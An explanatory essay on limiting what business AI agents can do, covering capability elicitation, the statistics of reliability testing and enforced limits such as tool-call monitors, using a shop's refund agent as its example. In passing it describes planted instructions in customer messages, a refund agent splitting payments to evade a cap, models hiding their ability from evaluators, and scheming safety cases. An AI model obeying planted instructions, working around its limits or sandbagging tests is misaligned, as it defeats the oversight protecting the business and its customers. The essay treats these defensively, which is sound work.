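# Controlling the capability and skill of a machine-learning system in a business setting

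## What it means to limit what a learned system can do

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. A developer collects data, chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable values (its *weights*), and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit the examples. The resulting program is called a *model*. Banks use models to score credit applications, factories use them to predict when a machine will need repair, and recruiters use them to sort job applications. Each of these models makes one kind of prediction. Large language models are more general. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word, and the resulting models can summarise, translate, write code or answer a complaint. An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools,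 such as a database search or a payment. The organisation that trains a model is its *developer* and the one that puts it to work is the *deployer*, though one firm may be both.

A company that orders ordinary business software can specify in advance what it must do. If a payroll program must never pay the same salary twice, a programmer writes that rule into the code, and an auditor can read the code to check it. A trained model learns from data instead, so it contains no such line for an auditor to read. *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2022) explains that learning from data gives better performance at lower cost than writing down experts' rules, but also produces unexpected results that are partly beyond the organisation's control, with "largely statistical guarantees" of performance. For instance, a model trained only to maximise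 the number of correct decisions may make far more errors about one group of people than about another, because the data held few examples of the first group.

A credit model can produce only a credit score, but no one has a complete list of what a language model might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that how and why such models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, even for developers. It adds that results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) cannot by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A firm that wants to limit such a system therefore has to find out what it can do while still deciding which uses to allow.

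### Capability, skill, reliability and permission

Suppose a hotel employs a trained pastry cook to wash dishes. She can make croissants, though nobody at the hotel has seen her do it. A *capability* is something a system would reliably succeed at if it were well prompted, equipped and directed to the task, whether or not it ever does it in use, so making croissants is one of hers. *Skill* is how well a system performs a given task in the conditions of its use. If the hotel moves the cook to the ovens, her skill is how good her croissants are on a busy morning, made with that kitchen's flour and oven. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and small changes in conditions, such as whether Tuesday's tray is as good as Monday's. *Permission*, for a computer system, covers the data it may read and the actions it may take. The cook's key to the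 cellar is a permission, and the hotel can take it away without affecting her baking.

The four need different evidence. One wrong answer is poor evidence about capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from chance variation in the output, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the program that reads the answers. Good conduct is also poor evidence about capability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These are the developer's own figures from one test, and they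 measure how often each model kept to a permission, not whether Astra would have been able to break it.

To find a capability, a tester has to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to do this with prompts, tools, examples or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate what a model can do. The underestimate may be very large. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave school-level mathematics problems to Qwen1.5-7B, a small model with public weights. With its weights unchanged, it solved 9.2% of them when the prompt asked for the answer alone and 64.4% when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step. In the gemma-2 family, the step-by-step prompt raised the smaller of two models from 5.8% to 13.3% and the larger from 3.0% to 66.6%. A buyer who had tried only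 the answer-only prompt would have picked the weaker model. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability *latent* if prompting or a direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and *absent* if only further training can supply it.

Developers and deployers may also overlook an ability because it does not appear in a model's output unless someone asks for it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined this gap between what models have learned and what appears in their stories and problem-solving answers. When explicitly asked for solutions that break with ordinary cause and effect, three language models produced them in 80 to 87% of trials. The researchers ran only 90 of these trials, which they added after the main study without preregistration. They present the results as a sign that the ability is present and do not estimate its extent.

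### What counts as being able

The definition of capability depends heavily on the word "would". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on a long philosophical debate about human abilities to explain what the word means here, and they reach their answer by ruling out simpler definitions. A model must succeed reliably, over many instances of a task. If one success were enough, a program that picks every word at random would be able to do almost anything, because with enough luck it will produce any text. Nor can reliability be judged only in the conditions the tester happens to use, since Qwen1.5-7B would then gain and lose its ability to do arithmetic with every change of prompt. It should therefore be enough that the model reliably succeeds in *some* set of conditions.

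Harding and Sharadin suspect that most practitioners stop at this point, which they think is too early. If a user tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the output will be correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. Their definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across instances of the task: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is an attempt at the task, then the output succeeds. They call this "trying" for short, without implying will or intention.

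This is usable because there is a test for whether a model is trying. Its output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For example, a model that is adding will answer 57 to both "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", but 58 if 23 is replaced with 24. A model instructed to output 57 fails the test because its answer stays the same when the number changes. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 may output 57 once, but will probably give a different answer when the question is merely reworded. A model can also try and still get the answer wrong. If its answers change with the numbers but are always one too low, it is trying to add but cannot.

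To evaluate a model on this account, a tester runs many instances of the task under several sets of conditions, discards every output that fails the test for trying, and looks for a set of conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed. The discarding has a consequence that a business should notice. Imagine a customer-service model that deflects 40 claims in every 100 and settles the other 60 correctly. The 40 do not count against its capability, but its skill at settling claims is 60%. (The evidence also weakens as the discarded pile grows, as Harding and Sharadin warn.)

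Balasubramanian and colleagues instead say a capability is present if the mean score, over questions and prompts drawn from stated distributions, is significantly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. A bad prompt therefore lowers the model's score. If a firm's staff wrote the two kinds of prompt in the Qwen experiment equally often, the firm could expect a mean score of about 37%. This average is closer to skill in the sense above. A firm can use the mean to decide whether the system is worth buying and the best case to decide what to guard against.

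Harding and Sharadin's account has difficulty with a model that never tries. Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between answers, and as a result the models seldom write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries, since adversarial prompts or a little further training bring the old behaviour back. But if the training had worked perfectly, so that no prompt could draw out an attempt, most people would say the ability was gone. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model may still have the ability, because it may still be true that it would succeed *if* it tried. They mention a repair, which is to add the requirement that some action by which the model would succeed is practically available to it. Availability depends on how much probability the model gives to texts that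 would carry out the action. This seems right as far as it goes, but it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, and very small probabilities are the hardest to detect with a finite number of tests.

The inventors of the test for trying concede that it has limits. It measures only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs for every input. In a task such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so the tester has little that is irrelevant to vary. In such cases, the tester may need to look inside the model.

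### What a test result depends on

Anyone who tests for an ability has to choose instances of the task and a rule for success, and these choices determine what the result measures. Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin who tells Ming vases from forgeries. If the tester shows him only Yuan vases, his score is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two are alike. If he has already seen all the test vases with their labels, he may be recognising them rather than detecting forgeries. An auctioneer who handles only those vases could still employ him. Similarly, a model that has memorised its test material can be useful within a narrow enough range of work, but its test record is worthless as a guide to its performance outside that range. This is one reason for a firm to write down a system's *operating conditions*, the range of tasks, inputs,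 users and tools for which it has tested and approved the system.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and count everything else as background conditions: the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's probabilities, hidden instructions, filters and tools. These conditions can change a model's score considerably, as results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, show. Testers run it through a *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings switched on. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises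 a long history where the official harness cuts off its oldest part.

OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a gap at least as striking for the newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that uses the developer's own features for managing context. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, the standard one because it compares all developers' models on equal terms. Results also depend on computing power. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual cap on how much an agent may use during a test changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The most relevant result for a buyer is the one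 whose set-up is closest to the buyer's own.

A firm can limit a system without changing what the model inside it is able to do. Harding and Sharadin suppose a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the system made up of model and filter lacks it. Real filters are imperfect, but the distinction still holds.

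### A shop's refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's message, finds the order, decides under the shop's returns policy whether a refund is due, then either pays it or passes the case to a member of staff, and writes the reply. It has four tools, which look up orders, issue refunds through the shop's payment provider, send messages to customers, and put cases in the staff queue. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a person must approve any refund above £100. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transfers of assets, and these refunds are an example involving small sums.

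The agent may refund an order that does not qualify, or refuse one that does. It may pay the wrong amount, or pay twice. It may treat two identical claims differently because one customer wrote more politely, which is a failure of reliability even if most of its decisions are sound. It may disclose one customer's address to another. It may follow an instruction that a dishonest customer has planted in a message ("the manager has already approved this"), or tell a customer that the money is on its way without having used the refund tool. Because it is built on a general-purpose model, it can also write computer code and give legal advice, which the shop does not want it to do.

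### Three places for a limit

A limit *in the model* changes the weights through the choice of training data, further training, or direct editing. The shop might train the model on thousands of past claims so it applies the 30-day rule more accurately, or try to remove its tendency to give legal advice.

A limit *around the model* controls what reaches the model and what its outputs can do, through its inputs, tools, access rights and required approvals. The shop can restrict the lookup tool to the orders of the customer who is writing, and can have the payment software reject any refund above £100 that a staff member hasn't approved. These are *enforced limits* because ordinary software or access rights apply them whatever the model outputs.

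A limit *in the job* reduces what the agent is asked to do. The shop might give it only claims for late parcels, or have it draft decisions for staff to send. If the shop just writes "handle only late parcels" in the prompt, it has set an *instructed limit*, which is stated to the model in words and holds only if the model follows it. If a sorting program sends the agent only late-parcel claims, the same limit is enforced.

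How many of these places are open to a deployer depends on where the model came from.

| The deployer | In the model | Around the model | In the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| trains its own model | data, training and weights | everything | everything |
| fine-tunes an open model | further training and edits to the weights, but not the original training | everything | everything |
| rents a model through an interface | nothing, or such further training as the developer offers | its own tools, access rights and approvals, but not the developer's filters or hidden instructions | everything the developer's terms permit |

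Even the option in the top row gives a firm less control than it seems to. A firm that trains its own model chooses the data and the objective, but the training procedure sets the weights, and the firm doesn't directly choose which abilities result. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, starts with abilities the model learned from someone else's data.

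Renting gives the deployer the least control over the model itself. Harding and Sharadin observe that the user of a commercial model behind a web application controls only the prompt. The developer fixes every other condition and may not disclose the filters and instructions it has added. A firm that connects its own software to the model has somewhat more choice, as the two settings in OpenAI's experiment illustrate, though the developer still decides which settings exist. Under all three arrangements, however, the shop decides what access the agent has to its order database, its account with the payment provider and its staff queue.

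## What a finite number of tests can prove

Even if the shop tightly controls its agent's access, it still has to find out how often the agent decides claims wrongly. It can test the agent on past claims whose right answers the staff already know, and count the mistakes. If the agent handles 300 of them without a mistake, its failure rate is probably low but may not be zero. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after that result.

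### A test without failures

Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning the probability that the agent mishandles a claim picked at random. If the results are independent of one another, the probability that it handles *n* claims correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 claims without a mistake 4.9% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would do so only 0.2% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

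*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this limit is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small. For 300 clean cases, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 claims, the shop needs about 30,000 clean cases, and somebody has to establish the right answer to each. At two minutes a case, that takes 1,000 hours.

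The 5% in this calculation is the probability that an agent exactly at the limit would make no mistakes in the test by luck. It is not the probability that this agent is worse than the limit, which also depends on how plausible a bad agent was before the test. A strict test also rejects good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5% of claims, half of what the shop would tolerate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 claims without a mistake.

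The limit also applies only to the failure rate across all claims. If 3% of claims are for more than £100, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine of them, and nine clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% on the expensive claims. A shop that cares most about those has to sample them separately.

### A test with a few failures

If the agent makes a few mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of making that many mistakes or fewer.

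| Mistakes | Upper limit from 300 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 | about 78,000 |

These figures hold only if the shop decides beforehand how many cases to run and how many mistakes to allow. An *acceptance test* is a test with a pass mark fixed in advance, used to decide whether to release a system. Suppose the shop plans 299 cases with no mistakes allowed, sees one mistake, and then adds 174 more cases to try to pass with one mistake in 473. An agent with a failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

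More often, the shop will want to correct the mistake, perhaps by rewording the agent's instructions. The corrected agent is a different system, and on a strict view its count of clean cases starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, support the strict view on the grounds that a repair may introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A failed test also gives little guidance about what to repair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining a model's internal workings, gives the example of a tester who finds that a threatening message gets a model past its safeguard. The tester then knows that the safeguard fails, but not why, or which part of the model is responsible.

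### Cases that resemble one another

Writing 300 good test claims is tedious, so a shop may write 30 and have a language model reword each of them ten times. If the agent treats all ten versions of a claim alike, the shop has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Usually the results for the ten versions will be only partly correlated. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases count as about 55 independent ones, which gives a limit of roughly 5%. Running the same 300 claims ten times measures consistency over repeated runs, but it doesn't provide 3,000 independent tests.

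Failures may also come in bursts because of the system itself, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in road conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknown numbers, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. If the two are equal, the results are independent, and if the second is higher, failures cluster. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the software consistent with what an assessor believed before the test.

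In one of the paper's examples, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000. If she is certain that the tests are independent, each test the system passes makes her more confident. If she allows some chance that they are positively correlated, her confidence rises at first but eventually falls, even though the system has not failed. This is because a very long run without failures could also mean that the test cases were too easy or that the checker was missing failures. In the paper's self-driving example, a few failures among many successes can lead to more confidence than no failures at all, because an isolated failure rules out the possibility that every result simply repeats the one before.

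Salako and Zhao use the most pessimistic starting beliefs that fit what the assessor has said, so someone with more information need not be so doubtful. But in an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, they warn that ignoring even slight correlation could, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. The shop can easily test the checker by adding some decisions it knows are wrong to the pile and seeing whether the checker marks them as wrong.

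### Very low failure rates

The number of tests needed becomes prohibitive when a failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

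Fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug to 0.0008 after they had removed six. Extending this trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

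Some engineers hoped to get around the limits of testing by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. A firm that has a second model check its first can make the same mistake of assuming independence. If each model misses 1% of claims, the pair will miss one in 10,000 only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely because the same claims are hard for both.

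Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion level. They add that checking whether each answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. A refund agent has a far easier target. Showing that it fails on only one claim in 10,000 is expensive but possible, so their argument does not excuse a business that has done no testing.

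Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the tests. If the observer begins with no view at all and then sees the software run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore one half. Counted in claims, a clean run of 300 gives the shop an even chance of another 300 without a mistake, and only a 9% chance of another 3,000. (More recently, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst-case value of this kind of forecast when the observer can state only some of her starting beliefs.)

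### What other evidence adds

Prior knowledge of a system can justify a stronger claim about it after testing. This is the main reply to the argument from test numbers, because engineers know how they built the system, how earlier ones performed, and how this one has done in service. Littlewood and Strigini accept the reply in principle and then ask how much each kind of evidence is worth. When the target is far longer than the test, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence. In their example, an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must more or less believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

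A supplier's record is one source for such a belief. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no earlier view of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten good systems in a row give 92% for the eleventh, provided that it resembles the first ten. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A simple design also helps, as does changing little from a version that people already trust. A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property, but it applies to a formal description and not to the product in use. Long service by many copies is stronger evidence. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but their operators could only know this after using them. Littlewood and Strigini judge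 that combining these sources supports a somewhat stronger claim than any one of them, but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that what anyone can show depends on the particular system, the evidence about it and the money available for testing. They denied that the 1993 paper had set a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as many readers believed. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought this left doubt about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. They also wanted more attention to the probability that a program has no faults at all, which affects how further tests change an assessor's confidence. When Salako and Zhao's assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system is free of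 faults, further tests without failures can no longer undermine her confidence.

This helps the shop with only part of its system. Salako and Zhao think that self-driving software cannot be expected to be faultless, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same is true of the model that reads customers' messages. But the few lines of payment software that reject an unapproved refund above £100 might well be faultless. Littlewood and Strigini recommended arranging what surrounds complex software so that nobody has to rely on it being extremely dependable. They cited British nuclear guidance under which safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

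### Test cases and cases in use

Every limit so far assumes that each kind of claim is as likely to appear in the test as in the agent's actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that when they wrote, there was no way to test software in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

Suppose that one past claim in 1,000 contained an instruction planted by a dishonest customer, and that the agent obeys every such instruction. A random sample of 300 past claims has a 74% chance of containing none, so the agent will probably pass. If more customers then learn the trick and planted instructions rise to one claim in 20, the agent will fail on 5% of claims, five times the limit the shop thought it had proved. The shop would detect the change by sampling claims after release, but could not detect it by analysing the original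 300 results.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves this formally for *black-box* tests, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. If a context is common in use but so rare in testing that the tester can expect to meet it at most a handful of times, some error in the estimated risk is unavoidable, even if the tester chooses each test based on earlier answers. The paper also proves that a tester who can probe the model's internal activity can overcome this limit. Few businesses could do so, because a firm that rents its model has no access to its internals.

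The model may also have seen the test cases during training. Talwar (2026) shows in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that when this might have happened, a tester who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can evaluate it accurately if and only if nearly all the inputs come from a small set. Customers' messages vary far too much for that, so the shop should test on claims it has kept private or claims that arrived after the model's training ended.

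### Equal scores, different models

When conditions change, one model may behave unexpectedly while another with the same score on a representative test does not. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on data held out from training. In their example of an epidemic, infections in the early weeks grow at a rate that depends on the difference between the transmission rate and the recovery rate. Many pairs of these rates give the same growth and fit the early data identically, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

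D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in larger models. They trained a model repeatedly, changing little except the random seed, a number that settles arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. After confirming that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out scores, they gave them *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. The models' scores fell by different amounts, whereas they should have fallen by about the same amount if the inputs were merely harder. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the distorted ones.

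D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a hundred versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between these associations and women's actual share of each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A recruiter choosing a version by its test score could not have known how closely its gender associations matched those shares.

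Fifteen models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records also had similar scores. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' performance fell and varied more. The models had been relying, to different degrees, on hospital routine. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary data, which suggests that a developer can sometimes prevent this kind of reliance without reducing accuracy.

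The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera, but there were only 287 such pictures. Among ten models for skin conditions, only one skin type showed variation that chance would not easily explain, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. All these models are much older and smaller than the ones firms now use as agents, so the size of the effect may differ in today's models. However, D'Amour and colleagues varied little besides the seed, and they expect that varying more training choices would have revealed larger differences.

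The shop's test result therefore applies to one set of weights. If the shop fine-tunes its agent again on the same claims, or the developer replaces the model behind the interface, the old result is weaker evidence about the new agent. The shop also has reason to add stress tests to its random sample of claims. It could score expensive claims separately, give the agent messages full of spelling mistakes, and submit the same claim once politely and once rudely to see whether the decision changes.

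### Showing that a system cannot do something

A system may show a capability only under some conditions. To show that the refund agent can write computer code, a tester therefore needs only one prompt that reliably gets it to do so, on enough new problems to rule out luck and memorized answers. To show that it can't, the tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and worked example that anyone might try. A failure may mean only that the tester didn't elicit the capability well, as with the answer-only prompt that hid most of Qwen1.5-7B's ability in mathematics. Tests are therefore better at supporting claims that a system has a capability, or performs well in the tested conditions, than claims that it lacks one.

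The 3/*n* limit does not remove this difficulty. If the agent refuses all of 300 randomly chosen requests for legal advice, it probably complies with fewer than 1% of requests drawn the same way. The limit does not apply to a customer who keeps rewording a request until one version works, because those requests are not chosen at random. A test may also miss something without any visible sign. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of evaluation, sets out conditions in which nobody could detect from a model's behaviour that it was performing below its ability.

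Developers run into this problem when they argue that a model is safe because it cannot do harm. Google DeepMind has made such an argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents counter-arguments. One is that the safety argument does not establish that its tests cover every part of situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind's own paper divides this ability into knowing facts about language models, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking new information. Another counter-argument repeats Butler and Finelli's point about aircraft. Where a system could cause severe harm, assurance typically requires a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate that by black-box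 testing alone, for conventional software or for AI.

Failed attempts to bring out an ability are some evidence that the model lacks it. A month of failed attempts by skilled people who are allowed to train the model further is much stronger evidence than an afternoon of failed prompts. But it doesn't give a percentage the way a test on 300 random claims does, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the ways of asking. The same difficulty applies to showing that further training has removed an ability.

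## Which limits can be guaranteed by design

Tests give the shop an estimate of how its refund agent behaves. An enforced limit in its payment software holds however the agent behaves.

### A check between the model and the action

A language model produces only text. To issue a refund, it writes a structured request that names a tool, an order number and an amount, and other software acts on the request. A limit can be enforced by checking the request before that software acts. Suppose the model requests a refund of $180. A checking program looks up the order in the shop's database and applies fixed rules: the order must belong to this customer, have arrived within the last 30 days, and have cost at least $180. If the request satisfies every rule, the program makes the payment with a password that the model never sees. Otherwise, the program refuses the request and tells the model, which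 can pass the case to staff.

The rules can be very short, like the small Python functions in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that test a tool's inputs and the state of the database. Firms can also buy the mechanism from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request an agent makes to its tools and evaluates it before allowing or denying it. The rules are kept outside the agent's code, so security or compliance staff can change them without modifying the agent.

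This gives the shop a guarantee about which actions can happen. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with a *guardrail*, which relies on the model being unlikely to obey a harmful instruction, so a persistent attacker can defeat it. In the paper's tests on real models behind an outside check, the only attacks that succeeded were ones the rules permitted.

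### When the guarantee holds

Security engineers call such a check a *reference monitor*. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's long-standing criteria for these monitors to AI agents. The monitor must run on every relevant access, the program it governs must not be able to modify it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show it is correct.

*Ring-0 by Default* points out that a check outside the model covers only the path it sits on, so a limit is guaranteed only if no other path gets around it. If the refund agent can also issue store credit, or edit the table from which the accounts department pays suppliers, the rules on the refund tool don't cover those routes. An agent that can run any code it likes with the shop's passwords has too many routes to list. It might also be able to edit the file that holds the refund limit, in which case the limit would not constrain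 it.

The easiest way to close off a route is to give each user or program only the access its task requires, a practice called *least privilege*. The shop could restrict the refund agent's message tool as well as its lookup tool, so that the agent can write only to the customer whose claim it is handling. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes an earlier system, Progent, that applies least privilege to agents' tool calls and prevents attacks from expanding an agent's permissions unnoticed. For agents near industrial control systems, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends giving the agent a separate list of tools for each task and blocking all outgoing channels once it has read confidential data.

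Under these restrictions the refund agent can still write computer code, but it has nowhere to run it. Legal advice is harder to prevent, because an agent that can send customers any text can send them legal advice. The shop could prevent this by restricting the agent to fixed replies, but it would lose much of the benefit of using a language model to write to customers.

A check that always runs, and that the model can't alter, may still apply the wrong rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule in Cedar, AWS's policy language, permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error in the supplier's own documentation is harmless, but an error in the other direction would pay out refunds above the limit. Staff can also write rules in ordinary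 language and have the AWS product convert them to Cedar, so somebody should read the converted rule before relying on it.

Rules that are sound individually may leave gaps when a firm combines them. *Tether* (2026) presents a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. It addresses this problem by verifying the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and compiling the verified policy directly into the monitor. Such a proof shows that the rules have the properties their author specified, but the author could still specify the wrong properties.

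A monitor also has to work out what a request would do. This is easy for a refund, which has a field for the amount. But a terminal command may start a script whose effects don't appear in the command, so *Tether* uses a separate component to infer them. Many firms instead have a second language model review such commands. *Ring-0 by Default* objects that the reviewing model reads the text of the action it is judging, so an attacker who controls that text can try to manipulate the reviewer too. Such a reviewer may be useful, but its verdict is another model's prediction, not an enforced limit.

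### The worst day for a refund agent

Suppose the shop opens a site for American customers, where the payment software caps each refund at $200 and allows 50 refunds a day. The agent can then pay out at most 50 × $200 = $10,000 a day. The shop can establish this without test cases or assumptions about its customers. The bound still holds if the developer replaces the model, or if every customer plants an instruction in their message.

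The bound does not show whether each refund is right. An agent that paid $200 to the first 50 people who asked each morning would stay within it. Suppose another agent pays 50 refunds a day averaging $40, and 1% of that money goes to people who aren't entitled to it. The expected loss is $20 a day, one five-hundredth of the bound. The shop can find out which of these agents it has only through tests and later checks on real claims. The bound is also daily, so a fault that nobody notices for three days may cost $30,000.

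A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total refunded on an order. The agent could split a $1,000 refund into five payments of $200, each within the cap. It could do this without any dishonest intent, because a model that is refused a $1,000 refund may try smaller amounts until the customer has her money. To prevent this, the payment software has to keep a running total for each order and compare it with the cap.

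The daily limit needs similar care. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can pay 50 refunds just before and 50 just after, which is $20,000 in a few minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. Two requests may also arrive together when the count is 49. If the program reads the count for both before updating it, it will allow both and exceed the limit of 50.

All these rules depend on what has already happened. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor whose rules can refer to an action's history, including which message led to it and which approvals came before it. With such a rule, the payment software could accept an approval only from a staff account, so a customer's claim that "the manager has already approved this" would have no effect. *ConfGuard*, which concerns agents for machine maintenance, adds a different kind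 of rule that rejects values physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine, wherever they came from. The shop's equivalent would be to reject any refund larger than the customer paid.

A monitor can block the model's actions but can't make it act. It can therefore ensure that no refund exceeds $200, but not that every customer who is owed a refund receives one. The daily limit of 50 refunds may even prevent this, because an honest customer has to wait once dishonest claims have used it up.

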